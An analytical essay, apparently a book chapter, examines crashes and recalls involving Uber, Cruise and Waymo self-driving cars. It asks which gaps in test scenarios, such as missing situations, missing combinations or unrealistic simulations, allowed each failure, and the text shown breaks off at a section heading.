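$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 3.6 \text{ m/s},$$

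or about 8 mph. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

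### A situation that Uber knew about

The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", or people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. Of the four kinds of gap, this is closest to a missing situation, although the company knew about the situation that its software's design left out. Uber trained its operators on a closed track with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

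Adding a simple jaywalking scenario might not have exposed the problem. As long as the software kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, it could sometimes predict that they would cross between crosswalks by extrapolating from their speed. A car might therefore have passed a test with a lone walker in plain view but failed with someone pushing a bicycle, whose classification kept changing.

The NTSB made no finding on which scenarios Uber had run in simulation. Uber may have had no jaywalking scenario, or the software may have passed one that was too easy. The software may also have failed such a scenario, with Uber relying on the operator to make up for it. In that case the tests exposed the problem, and the mistake was to trust the operator. The crash is therefore only weak evidence of a gap in the scenario set, though it is strong evidence of a gap in the design.

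### San Francisco: two collisions and a pull-over

Cruise commissioned two reports on the San Francisco crash, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on its technical causes and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both in a filing to a California regulator. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports' timelines and criticised some of their conclusions in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

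On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green and both cars set off, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and its driver later fled.

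The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi could no longer track her reliably. The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof, and she landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi detected that something was in the road, braked a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath.

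Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) says that the software's next response depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software located the impact using tracking data from just before it. But the woman was low on the ground and mostly hidden from the lidar, which could detect only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. According to Exponent, this led the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal collision.

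The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not classify the position as an acceptable place to stop. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The robotaxi stopped only because her body was resisting its movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car and triggered a safeguard against malfunctions, but it still hadn't recognised that there was a person underneath. Without that safeguard, the robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

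### Could the robotaxi have avoided her?

Cruise maintained that the Nissan's driver had caused the crash. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, because people usually need more than a second to react. It also concluded that an alert driver would have checked what the car had hit before driving on.

The first collision is harder to excuse when the driver is a computer. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided it by requesting the brakes 0.78 seconds before impact, when the woman landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds earlier. That calculation is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the robotaxi had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman also notes that the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was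 crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down.

### Why the pull-over rule was harmful

Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Stranded Cruise cars had already blocked streets in San Francisco. Engineers call a safe stopped state a "minimal risk condition", and the Cruise car was pulling over to reach one away from moving traffic.

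But the rule is safe only if the car knows where the person it hit is. Suppose that dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes (an invented figure). If $p$ is the chance that someone is caught under the car, pulling over is the better choice only when

$$p < \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

After a scrape with another vehicle, $p$ may well be that low, but it could not have been here, since the car had just hit something in the road and had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away. Cruise's collision software treated everything that wasn't a large object or a motor vehicle as a pedestrian, so failing to identify the woman as a person did not change the response. The software would pull the car over after any collision it classified as a side impact with a pedestrian.

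Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff, who could see and hear what had happened. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. A short wait would have done little harm, even if the collision had turned out to be minor.

### Which kind of gap?

Cruise's designers seem to have missed the combination of conditions behind the San Francisco crash. They had considered collisions with pedestrians, impacts to the front and side, and both kinds of stop. But they don't seem to have considered that another car might throw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path and that the pedestrian might end up beneath it, out of the lidar's view. The mislabelled map was also part of the combination. A test that ended at impact would also have missed the worst of the failure, because the car began dragging the pedestrian after it had stopped.

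Some evidence suggests that Cruise had not tested this combination. After the crash, it spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out when the fault could recur. Cruise said the review took this long partly because the circumstances were rare. Koopman reports that staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". People who see a situation that way are unlikely to have written a scenario for it, although these remarks don't establish what the company tested.

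The commissioned reports don't settle whether Cruise's scenarios lacked this combination of events or included an unrealistic version of it. Quinn Emanuel left Cruise's safety processes out of its review, and Exponent did not review the company's overall safety systems. Cruise also blacked out much of Exponent's technical analysis. Cruise may have had a scenario in which a car hits a pedestrian who stays upright and visible to the sensors. If the software passed that scenario, the problem was that it was unrealistic. A missing combination is more likely, but that is an inference from the design and from what Cruise did afterwards.

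### Human supervision and company conduct

Some would object that these crashes had more to do with people than with scenarios. The NTSB's finding on Tempe supports this objection, as it named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the pedestrian or hit her at a lower speed.

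Uber shares the blame for this. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency. Uber had put two people in each car but removed one about five months before the crash. It seldom reviewed its in-car camera footage, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year. Its emergency braking depended on the operator always being ready to take over, which was unrealistic.

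Still, the Uber operator's distraction explains only why nobody corrected the software's mistake. Cruise's car had no operator to correct such a mistake. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, and that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact.

Cruise's conduct after the crash was a separate failure. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise briefed regulators that day without mentioning it, relying on a video that poor internet connections kept interrupting. It also continued to tell reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and GM, found no proof of deliberate deception but called the suspension of Cruise's permit a "self-inflicted wound". The firm's report includes nothing about GM's internal discussions,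 as Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*.

None of this caused the dragging, but Cruise prolonged the danger by deciding to keep its fleet running. On 3 October, safety staff and engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided against it. The cars drove for another three weeks with the fault still in their software, although the scenario was now what ISO 21448 classes as known and hazardous.

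### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two operators and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also set up a separate safety department.

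The new software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second wait and let its own software brake hard even when that could only soften a collision. It also let braking build up four times as fast, so that 1.2 seconds of braking would take about 16 mph off the car's speed instead of 8, with the same maximum deceleration. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation shows that Uber had fixed the failure in Tempe, but a replay of one crash is weak evidence of how the software would handle other jaywalkers.

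Regulators moved more slowly. The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. It also recommended that Arizona approve companies' safety plans before granting permits. By November 2019, federal assessments were still voluntary and Arizona had no process for approving safety plans. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. But the order relied on companies to report crashes fully, and Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports on the San Francisco crash.

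California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. It then recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles. According to Cruise, a car with the updated software would have stayed still after hitting the woman. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

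NHTSA had been investigating more broadly whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) covers 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. Cruise had described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, though its count and NHTSA's may cover different driving. NHTSA found that the cars had tried to avoid all five collisions. It closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. The recall dealt only with what a car does after a collision, so it did not address whether the robotaxi should have slowed when the woman first stepped into its lane.

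## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars hit nobody, so the evidence comes from bus cameras, a school district's letters, a recall and two federal investigations. Waymo found and fixed one cause within two months of the first known event, but its cars kept passing stopped buses, and at least one later incident happened in a different way.

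### A conflict between two rules

A driverless car that stops in the wrong place can block a bus. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes software features meant to prevent this. When the software determines that the car is impeding a "priority vehicle", such as a public bus or a school bus, the car moves on.

The car must also wait for a stopped school bus while the bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm, a folding sign on the driver's side, is out. These two rules conflict if the software treats another car waiting for the bus as an obstacle.

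According to Waymo, this began only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped or was slowing down for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo does not describe the predictions, but perhaps the software predicted that the bus would pull away and calculated that the car was blocking its path.

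The features for priority vehicles were older than the August release, and the new predictions may well have been more accurate overall. Testing each part separately could therefore have missed the fault. School bus scenarios run on the complete software could have caught it, but only if they continued after the car stopped, because the car went wrong while it was waiting. The simulated bus would also have had to behave like a real one, since the fault was in how the software predicted what other vehicles would do next.

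### From the first event to the recall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds before the stop arm is in |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations (tickets) that Waymo links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
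| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |

With the new software, cars no longer prioritise moving out of a bus's way over staying stopped for its signals. Waymo had finished installing the fix more than three weeks before the recall, so the recall did not change how the cars drove.

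Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known event. NHTSA began with a media report about an incident that happened in Atlanta on the same day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus and away past its left side, close to children who were getting off. Waymo told Reuters that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle, according to The Autopian's *Waymo robotaxis under investigation for screwing up*. Waymo gives no location for its first known event, so it may or may not be the Atlanta incident.

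The fault probably does not account for every bus that Waymo's cars passed that autumn. Waymo's engineers found it while analysing "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had happened before. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's violations had another cause or Waymo had not yet linked them to the fault.

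### Violations after the fix

On 5 November, the day it began installing the fix, Waymo wrote to the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to say that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), and said that five of the 19 violations had happened since Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of the car, while the pupil was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

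Those five violations show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but they are weak evidence that the fix failed. All of them happened by 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the new software until the 17th, so the cars involved may still have had the old version.

In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA's defects director, Tanya Topka, asked Waymo whether it would pause during those hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to pause because it considered its fixes sufficient, Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

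By then, Austin's cameras had recorded another violation, on 1 December, described in CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. This one is harder to excuse, because every car had the new software. By mid-January the total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

The rate of violations may have fallen. The district had counted 1.5 a week up to mid-November, and five more followed in the next two months, which is a little under one per school week, allowing three weeks for holidays. At the old rate, the expected number for that time would be eight or nine, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in seven. Five violations are too few to tell whether the fix helped, but the fix didn't end the violations.

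In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman counts at least two failed attempts to fix the problem. Soon after the federal investigation opened, Waymo told Reuters that it had already improved how its cars stop for school buses. If that counts as the first attempt, the November update is the second, and Koopman's count is fair. The December recall only reported the November update, so it isn't a separate fix.

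### The remote worker's answer

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB account, describes the best-documented later incident, which took place in Austin on 12 January 2026. Just before 8 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

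The software then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Waymo told Congress that its remote staff answer questions and make suggestions, which the software can reject, but do not steer the cars (Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). In this case the car had already correctly stopped, and it resumed driving after a person gave it wrong information.

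The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, and "No" could answer either. The NTSB has not said what the worker could see or why they answered as they did, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

A simulation of the driving software alone would not reveal this failure. If the simulated remote worker always answers correctly, the car passes the scenario every time. If real workers answered wrongly once in a thousand times (an invented figure), ten cars would drive past illegally for every 10,000 stopped buses that prompted the question. To find the failure in advance, Waymo would have to test the staff together with the software, using the same images and time pressure as in service.

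Waymo could also change what its cars do when the software is unsure. The safest rule would be to wait until the possible bus moves or its signals clearly turn off. On 12 January, that would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute. A car could then wait a long time behind an empty parked bus, but remote staff can resolve that situation. Requiring a second person to confirm before the car passes anything resembling a school bus would keep most of the benefit.

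### Several ways to pass a bus

At least two separate causes can lead to the same violation, and there is some evidence for two more:

| Cause | Evidence | Likely gap in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The software predicts that a waiting car is in the way | Strong: Waymo identified it and filed a recall | Missing combination, or a scenario that ended too soon |
| A remote worker gives a wrong answer | Strong for 12 January, though the NTSB is still investigating | Unrealistic version, if the tests assume correct answers |
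| The software does not recognise some patterns of flashing lights | Indirect: Waymo has been collecting data on them | Missing situation, or lights that differ from real ones |
| The car approaches from an angle that hides the signals | Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta incident | Missing combination |

The evidence on light patterns comes mainly from Waymo's public statements. The company says in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that it worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate much the same in February, according to Medill on the Hill's *Tesla, Waymo execs testify in Senate's self-driving vehicles debate* (2026). Companies usually collect more data on things their software handles poorly, but they might also do so as a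 precaution.

The flash pattern may matter because a strobe is dark for much of each cycle, so a camera can take several pictures in a row with no light on. When two lights flash alternately, one or the other is lit most of the time. The bus on 12 January had strobing lights, and the software asked a worker whether its signals were active even though the weather was clear and the stop arms were out. The incident may therefore have had two causes, the software's failure to recognise the signals and the worker's failure to correct it. This is a guess, and the NTSB's investigation may rule it out.

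None of this shows which school bus scenarios Waymo had before August 2025. Waymo probably had some, because it tests obedience to traffic rules separately from collision avoidance. The scenarios may not have included a long enough wait, or the software may have passed them because the simulated buses were unrealistic. The software may also have failed a few and still reached the minimum score, in which case the tests exposed the fault but the threshold was too lenient.

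Waymo also tests new software on recorded traffic, which must include many real school buses. But a car that creeps past a stopped bus in these tests usually hits nothing, so the run looks like a success unless someone marks it down for breaking the law.

NHTSA asked Waymo for the information that would settle this in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It requested every test and simulation related to the problem, Waymo's method of detecting stopped buses, and its criteria for letting a car pass one. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

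### Seven buses in a car park

In early December, Austin ISD lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that his staff did everything Waymo asked, and that "another two or three violations" followed.

This kind of staging is good for studying how a bus appears in the car's sensor data. Engineers know exactly when the lights are on, so they can label the recordings correctly, and they can repeat an approach with only one thing changed. On the street, they would have to wait for a suitable bus to stop where they needed it.

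Four hours allowed only limited testing, however. If each run took two minutes, two cars could make 240 runs, or about 34 per bus. Testing each bus from four angles, at three distances and with three settings of the bus's lights would take 36. The district has 519 buses, and the tests covered only the light and weather in the car park that day.

A car park also lacks much of the traffic that surrounds a bus on the road. On 12 January, four other vehicles drove past the bus while the Waymo car was waiting. A bus parked for a test has no route to follow and no queue behind it, so the session was poorly suited to finding faults in how the software predicts a real bus's movements. It could still help with light patterns and viewing angles, but it could reveal mistakes by remote staff only if Waymo included those staff in the exercise.

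Engineers could make up for some of this in simulation by placing the recorded buses in busy streets. The simulated lights would have to match real strobes as the car's cameras capture them, or the scenario would have the same weakness as before.

After the session, Waymo would have needed time to process the recordings, change the software and test the new version, and Peña's testimony suggests that this work was still going on in February. The violations in the weeks after the session therefore don't show that it was useless.

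### Comparison with human drivers

Waymo stresses that no collisions or injuries resulted, and its recall report says that the pedestrian-detection sensors worked normally while its cars were passing the buses. That reduces the danger, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child can run out from behind the bus too suddenly for anyone to stop. In a statement quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, Peña said that high safety standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

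Waymo also points out that human drivers pass stopped school buses, and its Safety Board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. Human drivers set a low standard in Austin, where cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the school district began its current camera programme. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers, and the NTSB describes only the Waymo car as having stopped first.

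A fair comparison requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a stopped bus. Twenty-four violations in about half a school year is a rate of 48 a year, or 0.7% of 7,000. Waymo's cars were better than human drivers only if they made up more than about 0.7% of the vehicles that met stopped buses in Austin. That is possible for a large robotaxi service, but far from obvious. Waymo's statement to Fox 7 Austin cites 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, but that figure covers pedestrians in general and doesn't show how often its cars pass stopped buses illegally compared with human drivers.

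A police official in Austin told a local station that about 98% of people who receive one violation do not receive another, but that Waymo kept receiving them, The Autopian reported in *Waymo robotaxis are still not stopping for school buses*. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does and so has more chances to reoffend. But the cars run the same software, so a single update should correct all of them at once, while human drivers have to learn individually.

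### The 2026 recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA will assess whether the November 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

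This finding is more serious than Austin's five later violations because it suggests that NHTSA knows of many more. If NHTSA counted all 19 violations that Austin recorded by mid-November, at least 20 must have followed, but it may have counted differently. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the filing lists only eight citations from Austin and that the total is confidential.

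The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and the period afterwards is much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six months of school (invented figures), most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had halved. Investigators and school districts were also paying closer attention by then, so they probably missed fewer incidents.

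Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has "received no citations since March". This is compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. Citations are an imperfect measure, because the first known event did not lead to one and some districts may not have cameras like Austin's. But March to early November includes roughly five months of school, and Austin alone had been recording about one violation a week in the winter. If Waymo's cars were still driving there at school times, the absence of citations would be good evidence that they had improved. In that case, the changes responsible probably came after January, and the November 2025 fix had been too narrow.

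## Closed freeway lanes, flooded roads and police hand signals: Waymo's 2026 recalls

Federal investigators have not yet decided whether Waymo's school bus fix was adequate. Waymo updated its software in June 2026 to keep its cars out of freeway construction zones, but by mid-November they had driven into closed lanes eleven more times and California had banned them from its freeways.

Waymo filed two recalls over closed freeway lanes that year, one over flooded roads and one over police hand signals:

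| Recall | Problem | Filed | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026 | Flooded roads | 6 May | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and when the cars drive |
| 26E035 | Freeway construction zones | 12 June | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving, then new software |
| 26E086 | Closed freeway lanes | 19 November | 4,488 | None yet; Waymo keeps the cars off freeways |
| Second November recall | Hand signals | 19 November | 4,488 | New software, installed before the filing |

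Outlets give different vehicle counts for the November recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for each, which appears to be the whole driverless fleet. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) gives a consistent figure of "over 4,400". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the figure for the June recall. These totals reflect the size of the fleet, not the number of cars that malfunctioned.

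### Past the signs and between the cones

Construction zones were almost certainly not new to Waymo. Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that its cars had driven on California freeways for years before it began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

Waymo describes the spring failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, a car in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into a construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so if the closures had been marked on the cars' maps, the software could have chosen another route without reading the signs.

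On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo does not name the other hazards, but a passenger quoted in the Washington Times (2026) said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", so merging traffic may have been one of them.

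The two causes can work together. Waymo has not published how its software weighs hazards, but a simple rule shows the problem. Let $q$ be the probability the software assigns to a lane being closed, $c$ the penalty for driving in a closed lane, and $h$ the expected cost of staying in the current lane, perhaps because a truck is merging. The car moves into the closed lane when

$$q\,c < h.$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.3, $c$ is 10 and $h$ is 4 (all invented). The left side is 3, which is below $h$, so the car drives between the cones. Once inside, the lane may look like the safest part of the road because it has no traffic. Doubling the penalty raises the left side to 6, and the car stays out. But if the next cones are more widely spaced or badly lit and $q$ drops to 0.1, the left side is only 2 and the car drives in again. Correcting the priorities therefore helps only where the software already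 assigns a high enough probability to the lane being closed.

The Phoenix events suggest that Waymo's scenarios lacked ramp closures of this kind or had signs that differed from the real ones. In the Bay Area, the scenarios more likely lacked the combination of cones on one side and a competing hazard on the other. Both explanations are inferences from the causes Waymo gives, since it has not published its freeway scenarios.

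### The June repair and the autumn events

Waymo stopped or limited freeway driving again on 19 May. When it notified NHTSA of the recall on 12 June, it was still developing a fix. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

Waymo's new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone. Slowing the car limits the harm when the other measures fail, but it still depends on the software detecting a possible construction zone.

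Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Three of those entries presumably happened on 5 November, when three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, Waymo made another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing that Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones. None of the eleven entries led to a collision or an injury.

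The autumn events are better evidence about Waymo's scenarios than the spring ones. After the June recall, the company almost certainly had scenarios with closed freeway lanes, and it presumably resumed driving only after the software passed them. If so, the scenarios were missing some combination of conditions, or the simulated closures were easier to recognise than real ones.

Something may also have changed after June. The November count starts on 1 October, 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed. If the cars entered no closed lanes in those weeks, eleven entries in the next six weeks are hard to explain by chance. A later software release may have undone part of the repair. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system because no other cars could drive on freeways without a human. Wilkins reports that the autumn events involved the fifth and sixth generations, so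 Waymo had apparently extended freeway driving to newer hardware, on which the repair may have worked less well. Waymo may also have been driving many more freeway miles, in which case the rate per mile could have fallen even as the count rose.

Eighteen of that year's 24 entries happened on just four days: 19 April, 18 May, 5 November and 9 November. Every car runs much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. The software therefore probably got well under 24 different closures wrong. Once one car has entered a closed lane, the operator can send the others another way, an advantage that individual drivers lack. On 5 November, at least, Waymo did not reroute its cars in time to stop a second and third from entering the same closure.

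### California's ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The order became public six days later. It covers Waymo's two driverless permits, one for commercial service and one for testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The DMV called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people are working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* cites the DMV as saying that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the events of 18 May. So the regulator objected partly because the earlier fixes had not prevented further incidents.

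Waymo replied that the construction-zone events on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries, and it suspended freeway driving in its other cities too. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They may be rare relative to the distance driven, but Waymo would have to publish how many closed lanes its cars passed correctly to show this. Road workers behind a line of cones do not expect a car to come through it at speed. The lack of injuries is some comfort, but 24 entries are too few to show that the danger is small.

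The ban is narrower than the DMV's action against Cruise in 2023, when the agency suspended the company's driverless permits altogether. Waymo can still run its robotaxis on surface streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. The DMV had updated its rules in April 2026, and the update gave it new enforcement tools, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026).

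### Repairing a scenario and repairing its class

After a failure, engineers can rebuild the event in simulation and change the software until the car behaves correctly. This fixes the car's behaviour in that scenario, with its particular merge, cones and lighting, but the car may still fail at many other temporarily closed freeway lanes, whether they are closed with cones, barriers, flares or a parked truck.

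To tell the difference, engineers need a held-out test, made of situations they did not use while writing the fix. Suppose they collect 50 recorded closures, develop the repair on 30 and set aside the other 20. If the new software handles 29 of the 30 but only 11 of the 20, they have mostly repaired the scenarios they looked at. If it handles 19 of the 20, the repair probably also works on other closures like the ones they collected. It could still fail on a type of closure missing from the 50 recordings.

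Engineers also have to decide which situations belong to the class. Waymo's June recall was about "construction zones", while the November one is about closed lanes, a wider class because police also close lanes for crashes and debris. The June software also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, but Waymo describes that improvement as applying when a car detects that it might be in a construction zone.

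On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break run by the California Highway Patrol. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. The Waymo car tried to pass the patrol cars and, according to Rivers, drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

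Nobody outside Waymo knows how the software interpreted the patrol cars. It may have treated them as slow, erratic vehicles to overtake. If the June improvement depended on detecting a construction zone, it would not have helped here, because a traffic break closes the road without cones or signs. Most likely, the scenarios left out this situation, but the evidence is a video, which doesn't show how the software made its decisions.

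A wider repair can cause new problems. A car that treats every stray cone as a closure will brake hard on an open freeway, where the driver behind may not stop in time. Changing more of the software also creates more chances of a new fault, as Waymo found when its August 2025 release made cars drive past school buses. Hogan expects Waymo to deal with such situations one at a time, "recall by recall", much as people learn to drive, and for some situations this is probably unavoidable. But unlike a new driver, who controls only one car, a fleet that misjudges a closure can repeat the mistake seven times in a day.

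### A flood the car had detected

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It should not have driven on, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed".

Slowing down is a compromise between driving on and stopping. It suits shallow water, but in deep water a slow car still ends up in the flood. Waymo's report limits the defect to higher-speed roads, where the designers may have worried that a stopping car would be hit from behind. If their scenarios counted slowing as the correct response, they set the wrong target. The scenarios may also have missed the combination of flooding and fast roads, if all the floods in the set were on slow streets. The flooded scene Waymo used to illustrate its World Model in February was a cul-de-sac,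 so the company had at least thought about flooding, but one published example is little evidence of what it tested.

### An officer out of sight

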